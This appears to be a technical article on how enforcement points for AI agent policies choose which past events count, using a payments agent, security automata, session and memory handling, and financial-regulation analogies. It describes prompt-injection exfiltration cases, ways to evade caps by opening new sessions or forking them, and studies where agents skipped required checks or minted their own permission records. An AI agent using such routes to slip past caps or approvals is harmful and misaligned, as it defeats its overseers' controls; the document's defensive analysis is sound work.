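# Defining the history window for AI agent policies: sessions, subagents and shared memory

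## Rules that depend on past actions, and what a history window is

A history window is the set of past events that can affect whether a rule allows an AI agent's next action. Some rules need no window: "never delete the customer database" applies regardless of what came before. But "send nothing outside the company after reading a confidential file" is ambiguous until someone decides which readings matter, including whether a file read last week counts, or one read by a helper that the agent started. Any software that records past actions drops them at some point, so its designers set a window even if they don't notice. Computer security researchers have studied history-dependent rules since the 1990s, and the same questions now arise for language models that work for hours with access to mail, files and money.

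### The loop, the events and the enforcement point

An AI agent pairs a large language model with tools, which are functions that fetch information or change something in the world, such as reading an email or making a bank transfer. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe the usual cycle. A control program, called the harness, gives the model its task and the record of calls so far. The model outputs either the next tool call or a signal that the task is finished. If there is a call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the record and repeats the cycle, sometimes dozens of times.

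Each round produces events. An event is a recorded tool call, tool result, message or approval. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same list, and calls an event an action if it has outside effects or bears on security.

The record should include messages as well as tool calls. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) used a second language model to check an airline agent's bookings and cancellations against company policy. When this checker saw only the tool calls and results, it could not tell whether the customer had agreed, and none of 104 runs on tasks that required a booking or cancellation succeeded, compared with 26% when it also saw the conversation.

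The enforcement point is the component outside the model that allows or blocks each action before it takes effect. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a commercial example, a gateway that intercepts traffic between agents and tools and evaluates each request against written policies. Being outside the model matters because planted text can override an instruction in the prompt. Palumbo and colleagues gave an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small, old model, a document with hidden instructions to mail out top-secret data. The agent sent the data in all five trials when it had only a warning in its prompt, and in none of five when it had an enforcement point. This was a tiny test of a weak model, but the enforcement point's protection does not depend on how the model behaves, as long as every action passes through the enforcement point and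 the record of events is correct.

### Why checking single calls is not enough

The simplest enforcement point checks each call separately, for example whether the agent may use this tool, whether this recipient is on the list and whether this amount is under the limit. It misses harms made up of several permitted steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from accounts work. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send the external auditor summary totals only. A vendor's note contains planted instructions (prompt injection), and the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The mail tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name doesn't reveal the contents. Sending the file is a breach only because the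 agent earlier copied raw invoice rows into it.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example. An agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and uploads the report again. An enforcement point should allow the first upload and block the second, but the two commands are identical, so it cannot distinguish them by inspecting the command alone.

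Kang and colleagues give a short proof of this. Suppose the same call complies with the policy after one history and violates it after another. A guard whose only input is the call must return the same verdict both times, so it errs at least once. They also show how much squared error ignoring history adds when a guard outputs a probability. The added error is the variance of the probability that a call complies, taken across the histories that lead to that call and then averaged over calls. It is zero only if history makes no difference to that probability. In the airline policy they audited, 29 of 43 requirements depend on the conversation or on an earlier tool result, or 26 on their most cautious count.

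How many violations a monitor misses without history depends on the mix of violations. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor on 80 scripted violations that could be detected only from the history. It caught 69 with its accumulated state and 16 without it. In 120 attacked runs with a small open model, the agent carried out an unsafe action in 6 runs under the full monitor, 31 under the monitor without accumulated state, and 52 with no blocking. The memoryless check therefore prevented some of the harm but left most of it in place. In a constructed test set from *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), an allowlist without memory similarly let the agent reach a forbidden state in 33 of 48 cases of drift.

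Tiffany and colleagues compared history-dependent policies with plain lists of permitted tools, assuming that an attacker fully controls the agent. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of mostly short tasks, the history-dependent policies ruled out 93 to 95% of attacks and the lists 83 to 87%. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, the history-dependent policies ruled out 65% for one model and the lists 32%. The use of history may not explain all of that gap, because the history-dependent policies also limit the arguments of calls, which needs no history, and the Toolathlon attacks were designed to use tools that the task required.

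Human approvers who see only the next step are in much the same position. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw a short description of the action, and 32.5% when they also saw the exact arguments, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier events.

### A payments agent and its three rules

Consider a company's payments agent. It reads the accounts mailbox and the shared files, pays suppliers and writes to them by email. Staff give it tasks in sessions, a session being a series of requests that a system treats as one unit, usually marked by a session identifier. For larger jobs the agent starts subagents, which are further agents that each do part of the task. It also has persistent memory: information that it stores in one session and can retrieve in a later one. Each action happens on the authority of a principal, meaning an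 authenticated person, agent or organisation. Here that is usually the member of staff who set the task. The company imposes three rules:

- The confidentiality rule: after reading a confidential file, the agent sends no message outside the company.
- The spending rule: the agent pays out at most $10,000 per user per day.
- The approval rule: a payment above $1,000 needs a matching approval, for the same supplier and amount, within the past hour.

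The confidentiality rule is a prohibition rule, under which a past event can block a later action. An approval rule instead requires a past event before a later action is allowed. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) states the general form: an irreversible action on an object requires a prior approval for that object. The spending rule is a cumulative limit, which caps the count or sum of many actions. Three payments of $4,000 may each look unremarkable, but the third breaks the cap.

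### The confidentiality rule as an automaton

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) defines the security automaton, a precise tool for expressing such rules. It has a set of states, some of them initial, a set of input symbols (here, the agent's events) and a transition function that gives the possible next states for each state and input. The automaton runs alongside the monitored system, which Schneider calls the target, and receives each step the target is about to take as an input. If the automaton has a transition for that input from its current state, the step goes ahead and the automaton changes state. If not, the step would violate the policy, and the enforcement mechanism stops the target. Agent systems commonly refuse only that call and return an error instead.

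The confidentiality rule is close to Schneider's first example, which forbids sending after a file read. Its automaton needs two states, "clean" and "exposed". The payments agent starts in "clean", where reading a confidential file leads to "exposed" and every other event leads back to "clean". In "exposed", an external message has no transition, and every other event leads back to "exposed". Suppose the agent emails a supplier, opens the payroll file, reads two invoices and tries to email the supplier again. The first email passes. Opening the payroll file moves the automaton to "exposed", reading the invoices doesn't change the state, and the enforcement point blocks the second email.

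Schneider warns that the automaton captures the rule only if "send" covers every way of sending, and this applies equally to agents. For the payments agent, "send" has to include file uploads, calendar invitations and probably the free-text reference on a bank transfer.

The spending rule needs a running total as well as states. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), whose running example is also an email and payments assistant, enforces a daily cap with one counter per recipient and day. Before each transfer, the gate checks whether the amount already spent plus the new amount stays within the cap. The company's spending rule works the same way, but with a counter for the user instead of the recipient. Ray also shows that no gate that decides before a payment can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because the payment can't be recalled if the confirmation never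 comes. The company's three rules avoid this problem because they depend only on the past.

In Schneider's account, each new target gets a freshly initialised automaton, and a target may be anything from a single object to an entire system. This is awkward for agents. If every session of the payments agent is a target, a new session starts in "clean" even if an earlier one read the payroll file. If the agent as a whole is the target, reading one confidential file permanently blocks it from sending external mail.

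Earlier work on access control for programs faced the same problem. Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary (1998), in *History-based Access Control for Mobile Code*, kept a "selective history of the access requests" of each downloaded program, and noted that this history must persist to stop an attacker who splits a forbidden sequence across several programs. Abadi and Fournet (2003), in *Access Control based on Execution History*, made the rights of running code depend on all the code that had run before it in the same execution unit, and let designers choose whether that unit was a thread or a whole process.

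### The window defined

A history window makes the choice explicit. Let *L* be the log of all events, in which each event *e* carries a time *t*(*e*) and attributes such as its user, session and agent. A rule comes with a grouping key *k*, the attribute by which the enforcement point collects past events for that rule: conversation, user or tenant, for instance, a tenant being one customer organisation on a shared service. It also comes with a starting time *s*. For a proposed action *a*, the window is

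*W*(*a*) = { *e* in *L* : *k*(*e*) = *k*(*a*) and *s*(*a*) ≤ *t*(*e*) < *t*(*a*) }

and the verdict, allow or block, is a function *D*(*a*, *W*(*a*)) of the action and its window alone. Where several rules apply, the action goes ahead only if all of them allow it.

The company's rules fit this form. Under the confidentiality rule, *D* blocks an external message if the window contains a confidential read. Under the spending rule, *k* is the user, *s*(*a*) is the preceding midnight (if "day" means a calendar day), and *D* allows a payment if it and the payments in the window total at most $10,000. Under the approval rule, *s*(*a*) is one hour before the action, and *D* allows a payment above $1,000 if the window contains an approval for the same supplier and amount.

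Writing the rules out like this exposes gaps in their wording. Only the spending rule names both a key and a period, and the confidentiality rule names neither. The approval rule names a period but no key, so it doesn't specify whether an approval given in another session, or to another user, counts.

The enforcement point need not keep the whole log. The information it stores about the past is its enforcement state, which can be small: one bit per key for the confidentiality rule, one total per user and day for the spending rule, and a list of unexpired approvals for the approval rule. But a bit stored per user does not record which session the reading took place in, so a designer who later wants to group by session cannot recover that information from it.

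The definition contains four choices:

- Whose actions count? This is the grouping key *k*.
- For how long do they count? This is the starting time *s*, which policy languages express with time operators such as "within the past hour".
- Through what channels does history carry forward? A subagent may read the payroll file, or a note in persistent memory may bring its contents into a new session. The reading then falls inside the later window only if some mechanism passes on the key or a label.
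- Where is the history stored? The enforcement point can select only from the log that it has. A store that loses events at a restart, or that the agent can edit, shrinks every window although the rules stay the same.

A product may settle part of this for its users. In AWS's *Temporal policies*, for example, a "policy session" limits the history available to a rule. Some research systems replace the test *k*(*e*) = *k*(*a*) with a finer one. Palumbo and colleagues record which events may have influenced which others, and select for each action only the events that could have contributed to it. Sistla and colleagues put sensitivity labels on files and copy the label whenever the data moves, which lets their system distinguish the two identical uploads.

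### Five events, two verdicts

Suppose Ana, who works in accounts, uses the payments agent twice on the same day.

| Event | Time | Session | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:10 | A | The agent reads the payroll file, which is confidential |
| 2 | 09:14 | A | The agent saves a note on payroll costs to persistent memory |
| 3 | 14:00 | B | The agent reads a supplier's email about a late payment |
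| 4 | 14:01 | B | The agent retrieves the note from memory |
| 5 | 14:02 | B | The agent proposes a reply to the supplier |

In this example, the confidentiality rule's window starts at midnight, and only the grouping key varies. If the key is the session, the window for event 5 contains events 3 and 4. Neither is a read of a confidential file, so the enforcement point allows the reply. If the key is the user, the window contains events 1 to 4, and the enforcement point blocks the reply because event 1 is a read of a confidential file.

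The session key misses a leak if the reply quotes the note. The user key catches that leak, but it would also block a reply that gave only a payment date, and the agent could not write to any supplier on Ana's behalf until midnight. Neither key tracks whether payroll data reached the reply. A label on the stored note would track this more closely, but the system would need extra machinery to carry the label.

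A wider window can make a rule less strict. Suppose Ana approves a $3,000 payment in session A at 13:40, and the agent proposes it in session B at 14:05. If events are grouped by session, the window contains no approval and the enforcement point blocks the payment. If they are grouped by user, the window contains the approval and the payment goes through. Adding events can only turn "allow" into "block" under the confidentiality and spending rules, and only "block" into "allow" under the approval rule. Widening a grouping key shared by all three rules therefore tightens the first two and loosens the third. A missing event may let the agent leak data or overspend under the first two rules, while a missing approval only means the agent has to ask again. The approval rule becomes dangerous when its window includes too much, such as a colleague's approval given for a different purpose.

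## Choosing whose actions a rule counts

Grouping by session let Ana's reply to the supplier through, and grouping by user blocked it. A designer can choose from at least eight grouping keys, and each one misses some harm or interferes with innocent work. In the table, a task is one job a user gives the agent, and a conversation may contain several. An agent instance is one running copy of the payments agent, and the deployment is all the copies the company runs.

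| Key | Harm it fits | What it misses | Whom it blocks wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A call that is wrong whatever came before, such as a payment to a barred supplier | Any harm made up of several calls | Under an approval rule, everyone, since the window never contains an approval |
| Task | Actions that the user's request did not call for | Harm spread over several tasks | Users who add to a request halfway through |
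| Conversation | Reading a file and leaking it in the same exchange | Leaks and overspending split between conversations | Users who have moved on to an unrelated subject |
| User | Daily totals, and leaks through one person's stored notes | Two users whose actions are harmful only in combination | Users whose earlier work had nothing to do with the present action |
| Agent instance | One copy stuck in a loop | Anything that another copy does | People who happen to share the copy |
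| Deployment | Overuse of a shared account or service | Other software that uses the same account | Everyone, once one user has used up the limit |
| Tenant | A customer organisation exceeding its contract | Leaks between colleagues | Colleagues of whoever triggered the rule |
| Data object | Disclosure of a particular file, or payment of the wrong invoice | Contents that have lost their label, and totals over many objects | Users of a harmless extract that still carries the label |

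### Conversations, users and shared allowances

AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* compares four of these keys for the AgentCore gateway. The customer's application supplies a session identifier with each request, and the gateway checks history-dependent rules against the events recorded under that identifier for that caller. If the application uses a new identifier for every request, the gateway has no earlier events to check, so caps and prohibitions stop working. An identifier per task suits a multi-step job such as processing an order, but the application must keep track of which request belongs to which task. AWS recommends starting with one identifier per conversation, because users understand that boundary, and because limits reset when a new conversation begins. An identifier per user suits a rule such as "no more than ten transfers a day", but unrelated tasks then draw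 on the same allowance.

Each new conversation resets the count, which is convenient but makes the conversation a poor key for the company's spending rule. In AWS's banking example, the gateway permits three transfers in a session and refuses the fourth, but a new session permits three more. Anyone who can open a new conversation can therefore restart the count.

A per-user identifier closes that gap but creates a smaller problem. AWS's sessions expire only after 24 hours without activity, so if Ana works every weekday under the same identifier, her session lasts from Monday to Friday. A "daily" cap on that session would not reset overnight unless the rule had its own time limit or the application added the date to the identifier.

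The user key also requires each request to carry the person's identity. Many companies connect an agent to its tools through one shared credential, and an enforcement point that receives only this credential will treat all staff as one user. AWS describes a software service that avoids this by passing a claim about the individual user inside the token, which lets the gateway keep separate histories for people who share an application.

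Any cap applied per agent instance is weak, because each new instance gets its own allowance. Docker says agents in its tool share a budget because a run could otherwise multiply its maximum cost by starting more subagents. But each new session gets a new budget, so Docker's limit has the same gap as AWS's transfer limit.

A designer can use different keys for different rules. Omnigent, an open-source tool from the data and AI company Databricks, wraps existing coding agents and checks what they do. *Contextual Policies in Omnigent*, by Zaharia, Nasi and colleagues, describes a policy as a function that takes its stored state and a new event, and returns an updated state and a decision. The Omnigent server stores a separate state for each policy and session. Its cost policy tracks how much a session has spent on model calls, asks the user whether to continue at a soft threshold, and at the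 hard cap blocks the expensive model until the agent switches to a cheaper one. This session cap catches a runaway job early, and a company can add a daily cap per user so that nobody runs up a large bill over many conversations.

Omnigent's policy for Google Drive comes closer to using data objects. By default, the agent may edit only documents that it created in the same session. Once it opens a document that the company has marked confidential, it may write only to documents in the confidential set, and no longer to other files it created earlier. This prevents the agent from copying confidential text into a less protected file. But the restriction belongs to the session, so a later session would start without it.

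Attaching the history to the data would catch some leaks that grouping actions by person cannot. Suppose Ben, who works in payroll, copies salaries into a shared spreadsheet, and Ana later asks the agent to send that spreadsheet to a supplier. Ana's history contains no read of a file marked confidential, but a label that follows the salaries into the spreadsheet would expose the problem, as would the causal event graphs that Palumbo and colleagues use. However, if Ben types the salaries in by hand, or the model restates them from memory, the enforcement point may have no label to copy.

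### One policy per task: Sapien

Google's Sapien, built by Tiffany and colleagues, is the most thoroughly measured example of a task key. Before the agent starts work, a separate language model receives the user's prompt and the tool documentation and writes a policy for that one task. This model does not see emails or web pages, so text planted in them cannot influence the initial policy.

The policy is a regular expression that describes the sequences of tool calls the agent may make. For the prompt "Pay my Acme invoice", it requires the agent to read the list of invoices before paying, fixes the payee as Acme, and accepts only an amount that appears in the list. Sapien compiles the expression into an automaton like the one for the confidentiality rule, but adds variables that hold the results of earlier calls. The same email search might begin either of two subtasks, so Sapien keeps every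 combination of automaton state and variable values that fits the calls so far. It allows a new call if at least one combination permits it.

Some prompts refer to a document for the details, as in "do the tasks on my TODO list". The first policy permits only fetching the list, and Sapien generates the rest of the policy from the list's contents. Someone who can edit the list can therefore widen the policy. For properties that ordinary code can't check, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a file, a policy can call a language model to answer a yes-or-no question.

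Sapien's policies ruled out most attacks in the tests reported above, and Tiffany and colleagues also measured how many tasks agents could still complete under them. On AgentDojo's 97 tasks, agents under Sapien completed one to five fewer than unrestricted agents, depending on the model. On all 108 Toolathlon tasks, with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the success rate stayed within 4% of the unrestricted agent's. They also ran 20 of these tasks with four models. Agents under Sapien succeeded in 43 of those 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy, and Sapien ruled out 62.5 to 85% of attacks, compared with 22.5 to 35% for lists of permitted tools.

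The main drawback was the added running time. An average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it, and on AgentDojo's short tasks, writing the policy took about two thirds of the running time. More than 80% of the attacks that succeeded on each benchmark depended on the meaning of some content, such as the text of a message, which fixed checks cannot evaluate. A vague prompt such as "handle my inbox" also produces a broad policy.

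These results are good evidence that a narrow key can be both usable and protective when the harm is an agent departing from what the user asked. They don't cover harm that accumulates across tasks, because every attack in the evaluation took place within a single task. If Ana asks for a $4,000 payment in each of three separate tasks, each task's policy will permit its payment even though the total is $12,000, so enforcing the company's $10,000 cap needs a different window.

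### Wide windows for prohibitions, narrow ones for approvals

As Ana's $3,000 approval showed, a wider window can tighten a prohibition but loosen an approval rule, so no single key is cautious for both. Keying by user instead of by conversation widens the window if each conversation belongs to one user. In a group chat, neither window contains the other, so neither is wider. A designer who wants to err on the side of blocking needs a wide key for prohibitions and a narrow one for approvals within the same agent. Omnigent can support this because each policy has its own state. In AgentCore, a request carries one session identifier, so the prohibitions and approvals that the gateway checks on that request share a session boundary. The designer can narrow the approvals only through the rules' other conditions.

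In AWS's software deployment example, the rule permits a deployment only after the agent has run the tests in the same session. If each user had only one session, a test run in the morning would permit an afternoon deployment of different code.

A rule can be too broad in what an approval covers, as well as in whose approvals it counts. *When Consent Outlives Context*, a 2026 paper on agents that reuse earlier approvals, compares several ways of storing them. One scheme stores approvals by operation, so approving one call authorises later calls of the same operation whatever their arguments. For the payments agent, Ana's approval of one bank transfer would then cover any transfer to anyone. A stricter scheme ties the approval to the exact resource. Another carries over nothing from earlier tasks, so any side effect the current task does not authorise needs a fresh approval.

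The company's approval rule requires the same supplier and amount, but it can still let one approval cover two payments. Suppose Ana approves $3,000 for a supplier at 13:40 and the agent pays at 13:45. At 14:05, in another conversation, the agent reads a forged reminder and proposes the payment again. If the window is grouped by user, it contains a matching approval less than an hour old, and the supplier gets paid twice. Grouping by task blocks the second payment if the two conversations are separate tasks, but it would not stop the agent from repeating the payment within the same task.

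The better fix is to make each approval valid for one payment of one invoice. This makes the rule a mixture, because the agent may pay only if the window contains an approval and no payment that has already used it. The window for approvals should be narrow because they permit payment, while the window for earlier payments, which forbid it, should cover everyone who might pay the invoice. Cancellations also need a wide window, since a narrow one would miss Ana cancelling her approval in a different conversation. A spending cap becomes a mixture too if refunds restore part of the allowance, since a wider window might include a refund and permit a payment that a narrower one would block.

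Agent designers have given little attention to withdrawing authority. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 72 dealt with authority. It found many mechanisms for granting and checking permissions, but almost none for revoking them, letting them expire, or auditing whether the agent's authority was still current when it acted.

An approval rule should also specify who can produce the event it looks for. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent's own action log was fed back into the history from which a language model wrote its memory. Over three rounds, the model created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own log lines, compared with 4 in a control with neutral content. The main harm was to legitimate work, as the rate of legitimate actions fell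 by 14.3 percentage points while unauthorised actions rose by less than three. An enforcement point can avoid mistaking an agent's log for permission by accepting approvals only as authenticated events from a person entitled to give them.

Narrow approval windows mean more prompts, and people tire of being asked. *The Memory Trap* (2026) examined how agents might interpret that impatience. An agent asks for confirmation before a low-stakes operation, such as deleting a stale TODO file. The user replies with, for example, "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent writes a note to its memory. The researchers then gave agents scenarios with much higher stakes and counted how often they acted without a required check. They conclude that agents overgeneralise from such harmless exchanges. So a designer who wants fewer prompts should raise the amount above which payments need approval,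 or let one approval cover a list of named invoices, because both are safer than letting old approvals accumulate.

### When one person's actions count against another

Widening a prohibition makes it safer only in that it blocks more. If the confidentiality rule used the whole deployment as its key, an attacker could stop external mail for every user by getting one agent to open one confidential file. A shared spending cap is open to similar abuse, and it can also block legitimate payments when there is no attacker. If Ben pays $9,500 in the morning, Ana cannot pay a $600 bill in the afternoon.

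AWS warns against using a single session identifier for all users for this reason. Callers can also share a history by accident on a gateway without authentication if they supply the same identifier. One caller's actions then count towards another's limits. AWS calls history-dependent rules on such gateways advisory only. The rules can still enforce a global total, but they cannot distinguish between callers.

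Refusals under a shared window also leak information. Suppose the deployment has a daily cap of $10,000, and the enforcement point refuses Ana's $4,000 payment and then allows one of $3,000. Ana can work out that her colleagues have paid more than $6,000 and at most $7,000 that day. Under a deployment-wide confidentiality rule, she can infer from a blocked email that somebody has opened a confidential file.

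Detailed error messages make this worse. Sapien tells the agent which argument failed which check and includes the check's source code. This helps the agent correct itself and does little harm when the history comes from the user's own task. With a shared history, the same message could disclose a colleague's actions. A vaguer message hides the details but not the refusal itself, so a company that wants a shared window has to either accept some leakage or send blocked actions to a reviewer who is entitled to see everyone's history.

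### How financial regulators attribute transactions

Financial regulators have long had to decide whose transactions to add together, because people split them to stay under a threshold. US banks must report large cash transactions. Under 31 CFR 1010.313 (eCFR, *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*), a bank treats several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and that either the cash in or the cash out totals more than $10,000 in one business day. All the bank's domestic branches count as one institution. The Treasury is considering higher reporting thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026), but a higher threshold would not by itself change how banks attribute transactions.

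"By or on behalf of" combines two keys: the person who carries out the transaction and the person whose money it is. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the rule, gives an example in *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012). Someone deposits $5,000 into a personal account and, later that day, $6,000 into an employer's account. The bank must report the combined $11,000 because the same person made both deposits, even though the money belongs to two parties.

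The payments agent's rule needs a similar distinction. "By" has to refer to the member of staff who gave the instruction, because if it referred to the agent, all the company's payments would count together. If Ana orders $6,000 of payments in her own name and $5,000 while standing in for Ben, a rule modelled on FinCEN's would count $11,000 for Ana and $5,000 for Ben, and the second instruction would put Ana over her limit.

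FinCEN also addresses people who control several identities. Banks presume that separately incorporated companies are independent even if they have the same owner, but evidence can overturn the presumption, for example if the companies share staff and an address, or if one repeatedly pays the other's expenses. An agent policy could start with the same presumption about separate user accounts.

An earlier ruling, FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2003), closely resembles the case of two agent instances. A customer gives $7,000 in cash to one agent of a money transmitter and $7,000 to another on the same day. Neither agent knows about the other transaction, but the transmitter knows about both, so it has to file the report. The total cash received would be the same even if the money went to two different recipients. Similarly, if two copies of the payments agent each pay $7,000 for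 Ana, only a component with access to both payments can apply the cap. The parallel is limited because the transmitter reports after the event and only on what it knows, whereas an enforcement point has to apply the cap before the payment and needs the full count by then.

Commodity regulation goes further and makes control a criterion. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) caps how many futures contracts in a commodity such as corn one trader may hold. Under 17 CFR 150.4, part of the CFTC's *Limits on Positions* (2017), a trader must add together all accounts in which they control the trading or own at least 10%. People who act together under an agreement, even an implied one, count as a single person. Anyone who controls several accounts with substantially identical trading strategies must also combine them, even where an exemption would otherwise apply. This last rule suits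 fleets of agents, since copies with the same instructions will tend to respond to the same email in the same way.

The CFTC's exemptions are relevant to the problem of leaking refusals. An owner does not have to count a company's positions if the two trade independently, do not know each other's decisions and have procedures that stop them seeing each other's trades. Another exemption applies where sharing the information would create a reasonable risk of breaking the law. The regulation therefore accepts a less complete count to protect confidentiality. This part of it has been tested less than its age suggests. The CFTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities Under OMB Review* (2026) notes that traders do not submit the reports that 150.4 provides for, because the agency has waived enforcement through a series of no-action letters since the rule took effect.

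### Keys for the payments agent

The company's three rules need three different keys.

| Rule | Key | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality rule | The user, across all conversations and agent instances; the data object as well, wherever labels reliably follow the data | Persistent memory can carry payroll data from one of Ana's conversations to the next, so a conversation key is too narrow. A deployment key would let one read silence everybody. The user key will block some harmless emails, which a reviewer can release. |
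| Spending rule | The member of staff who gives the instruction and, if different, the person on whose behalf they act; both totals must stay within the cap | A conversation key resets with each new conversation, and an instance key gives every copy a new allowance. A key shared by all staff would let Ben use up Ana's limit and let Ana infer Ben's spending. A cap on the company's total should be a separate rule. |
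| Approval rule | For approvals, the current task and the exact invoice; for withdrawals and payments already made, the invoice across the whole company | An approval from another task may have had a different purpose. A payment or withdrawal anywhere in the company should end the approval, or the agent could pay the same invoice twice. |

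## Keeping history intact when sessions restart or work is split

The keys proposed for the payments agent work only if the enforcement point still has the relevant history when the next action arrives. Many products store history per session, so a new session resets the confidentiality rule's automaton to "clean" and the spending rule's total to zero, and drops any earlier approval.

A limit of *n* actions per session permits *nk* actions over *k* sessions, so a limit of three transfers per session permits 30 over ten sessions. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a version of this rule and warns that it is "not a security control against a determined caller", since the caller supplies the session identifier. Rewording the rule would not remove this weakness, because AWS's policy language ties every recorded event to its session and a condition can match only events from the current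 session.

Limits on money also multiply with the number of sessions. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes a private banking agent with a trading cap of $60,000 per session. Once the agent reaches the cap, the gateway refuses every trade until a new session begins, so five sessions in a day permit up to $300,000 in trades. Anthropic also sets the budget for its managed agents per session, and a deployment gives the same budget to each session it starts. Ten sessions with a budget of $125 each can therefore cost about $1,250.

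### A test for which rules survive splitting

Some rules can be enforced just as well when sessions split a history. Suppose a complete history is divided into parts, with each event in exactly one part and the order unchanged, and the enforcement point checks each part separately. These checks are enough to enforce a rule if, for every history and every way of dividing it, the whole history complies whenever all its parts do.

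| Rule | A history that violates it | The same history in two sessions | Does the rule survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No single payment above $5,000 | One payment of $6,000 | One session still contains a $6,000 payment | Yes |
| Spending rule | Three payments of $4,000 in a day | $8,000 in one session and $4,000 in the other, both under $10,000 | No |
| Confidentiality rule | The agent reads the payroll file, then emails a supplier | The reading is in one session and the email in the other | No |
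| Approval rule | A payment of $3,000 without an approval | The payment still has no approval | Yes, but it now also blocks payments whose approval is in the other session |

One example can show that a rule fails when a history is split, but not that it survives every split. A rule survives if removing earlier events can never turn a block into an allow. Splitting only removes events from an action's past, so an action that breaks such a rule in the complete history also breaks it in its own part. The cap on single payments meets this condition because it ignores earlier events. The approval rule meets it because a payment with no earlier approval in the complete history has none in any part of it.

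Under the approval rule, splitting the history means the agent has to ask again, as in the example of Ana's $3,000 approval. The rule still works after a split only in its simple form, where approvals can't be withdrawn. If Ana can withdraw an approval, the history "approve, withdraw, pay" violates the rule, but it can be split into "approve, pay" and "withdraw", which both comply.

If the enforcement point loses its record of past actions, a rule about their order can block a permitted action or allow a forbidden one. Suppose a policy in Tiffany and colleagues' Sapien permits the agent to read the invoice list and then pay Acme once. If the record were lost after the agent read the list, the enforcement point would refuse the payment, because no permitted sequence starts with a payment. If the record were lost after the payment, the agent could read the list and pay Acme again.

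*Cordon* (2026), which treats an agent's tool calls as transactions, generalizes the argument that a guard cannot judge a call from the call alone. An enforcement mechanism observes only a projection of the history (a part or summary of it), and it can't reliably decide on an action if a violating history and a valid one have the same projection. With a session key, the projection is the current session. If the two histories look the same within that session, a better rule there would not help, and the enforcement point needs more of the history.

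### How systems lose history in ordinary use

This can happen without an attack, and the most common cause is probably a new conversation. In AgentCore, the first request with a new identifier creates a session, with no separate registration step. AWS provides no way to close a session explicitly, so the application just stops using the old identifier.

Idle timeouts are confusing because several apply at once. AgentCore ends a policy session after 24 idle hours, and it deletes events once they are 24 hours old, even in an active session. The runtime session, in which the agent's own program runs, can end after a period of inactivity that AWS's customer sets, from one minute to eight hours. The gateway can also keep a connection session with each client, which lasts one hour by default and at most eight, according to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. If an application creates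 a new policy identifier whenever one of the shorter sessions ends, Ana's spending total could reset to zero while she is at lunch.

If the enforcement point keeps its state only in memory, a crash separates the events before it from the events after it. Failover to a standby server has the same effect unless both servers use the same store. Tool servers have had this problem with their own sessions. The Agentic AI Foundation describes servers that held sessions in memory and relied on load balancers to send each client back to the same machine. Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* explains that when that machine restarted, the client could lose its state and have to start again.

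The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard many agents use to call their tools, removed sessions in its July 2026 version. Requests no longer carry a session header, and any server can handle any request. A tool server that needs to remember something creates a handle, such as a shopping basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument in later calls. This makes servers more robust, but an enforcement point that grouped events by the session header can no longer do so once the company upgrades. A handle is a poor replacement for the header because the model may omit it or pass the wrong one.

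A session forks when a user returns to an earlier point in a conversation and continues differently, or when a program runs two continuations in parallel. If both branches keep the same policy identifier, they share one history and the fork causes no problems. If one branch gets a new identifier, it starts with an empty history, like any new session. But if the system copies the enforcement state into each branch, the survival test no longer applies, because an event now belongs to more than one part. Suppose the limit is three transfers and the agent has made two when the session forks into two branches. Each branch has one transfer left, so the total can reach four. In general, with a limit of *n*, a fork into *m* branches after *j* transfers permits up to *j* + *m*(*n* − *j*) transfers. The copied state also includes any unused approval, so both branches can pay the same invoice even if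 the rule makes each approval valid only once.

Policy updates can also erase history. When a customer adds or changes a history-dependent rule, AgentCore ends the open policy sessions, because events recorded under the old rules may not fit the new ones. The next request under an old identifier fails with a conflict error, and AWS tells customers to start a new session and resend the request. The new session has no history, so a stricter rule can temporarily allow more than the old one did. Suppose the company enforces its daily cap through AgentCore with one session per user, and Ana has spent $9,000 by noon, when the company lowers the cap from $10,000 to $8,000. Her new session starts at zero, so the agent can pay another $8,000 for her, for a total of $17,000. Under the old cap, the total would have stopped at $10,000.

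History can be briefly incomplete even when nothing has failed. AgentCore records a tool's response shortly after the call finishes, so a rule that checks for the response may miss it if the next request follows immediately. If the rule requires an approval, this only causes a refusal, but the confidentiality rule could let a message out. The confidentiality rule should therefore match the request to read the file, which the gateway records when it authorises the read.

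### Remedies, their costs and the signs that they are needed

The first three remedies build on each other. For example, a second count per user is only as reliable as the evidence of the user's identity.

| Remedy | Cost | Sign in the logs that the company needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Let the enforcement point issue or bind the session identifier | Someone has to maintain the link between identifiers and conversations, and a fault there stops new work | One user has many identifiers with few events each, or a new identifier appears soon after a refusal and the same action follows |
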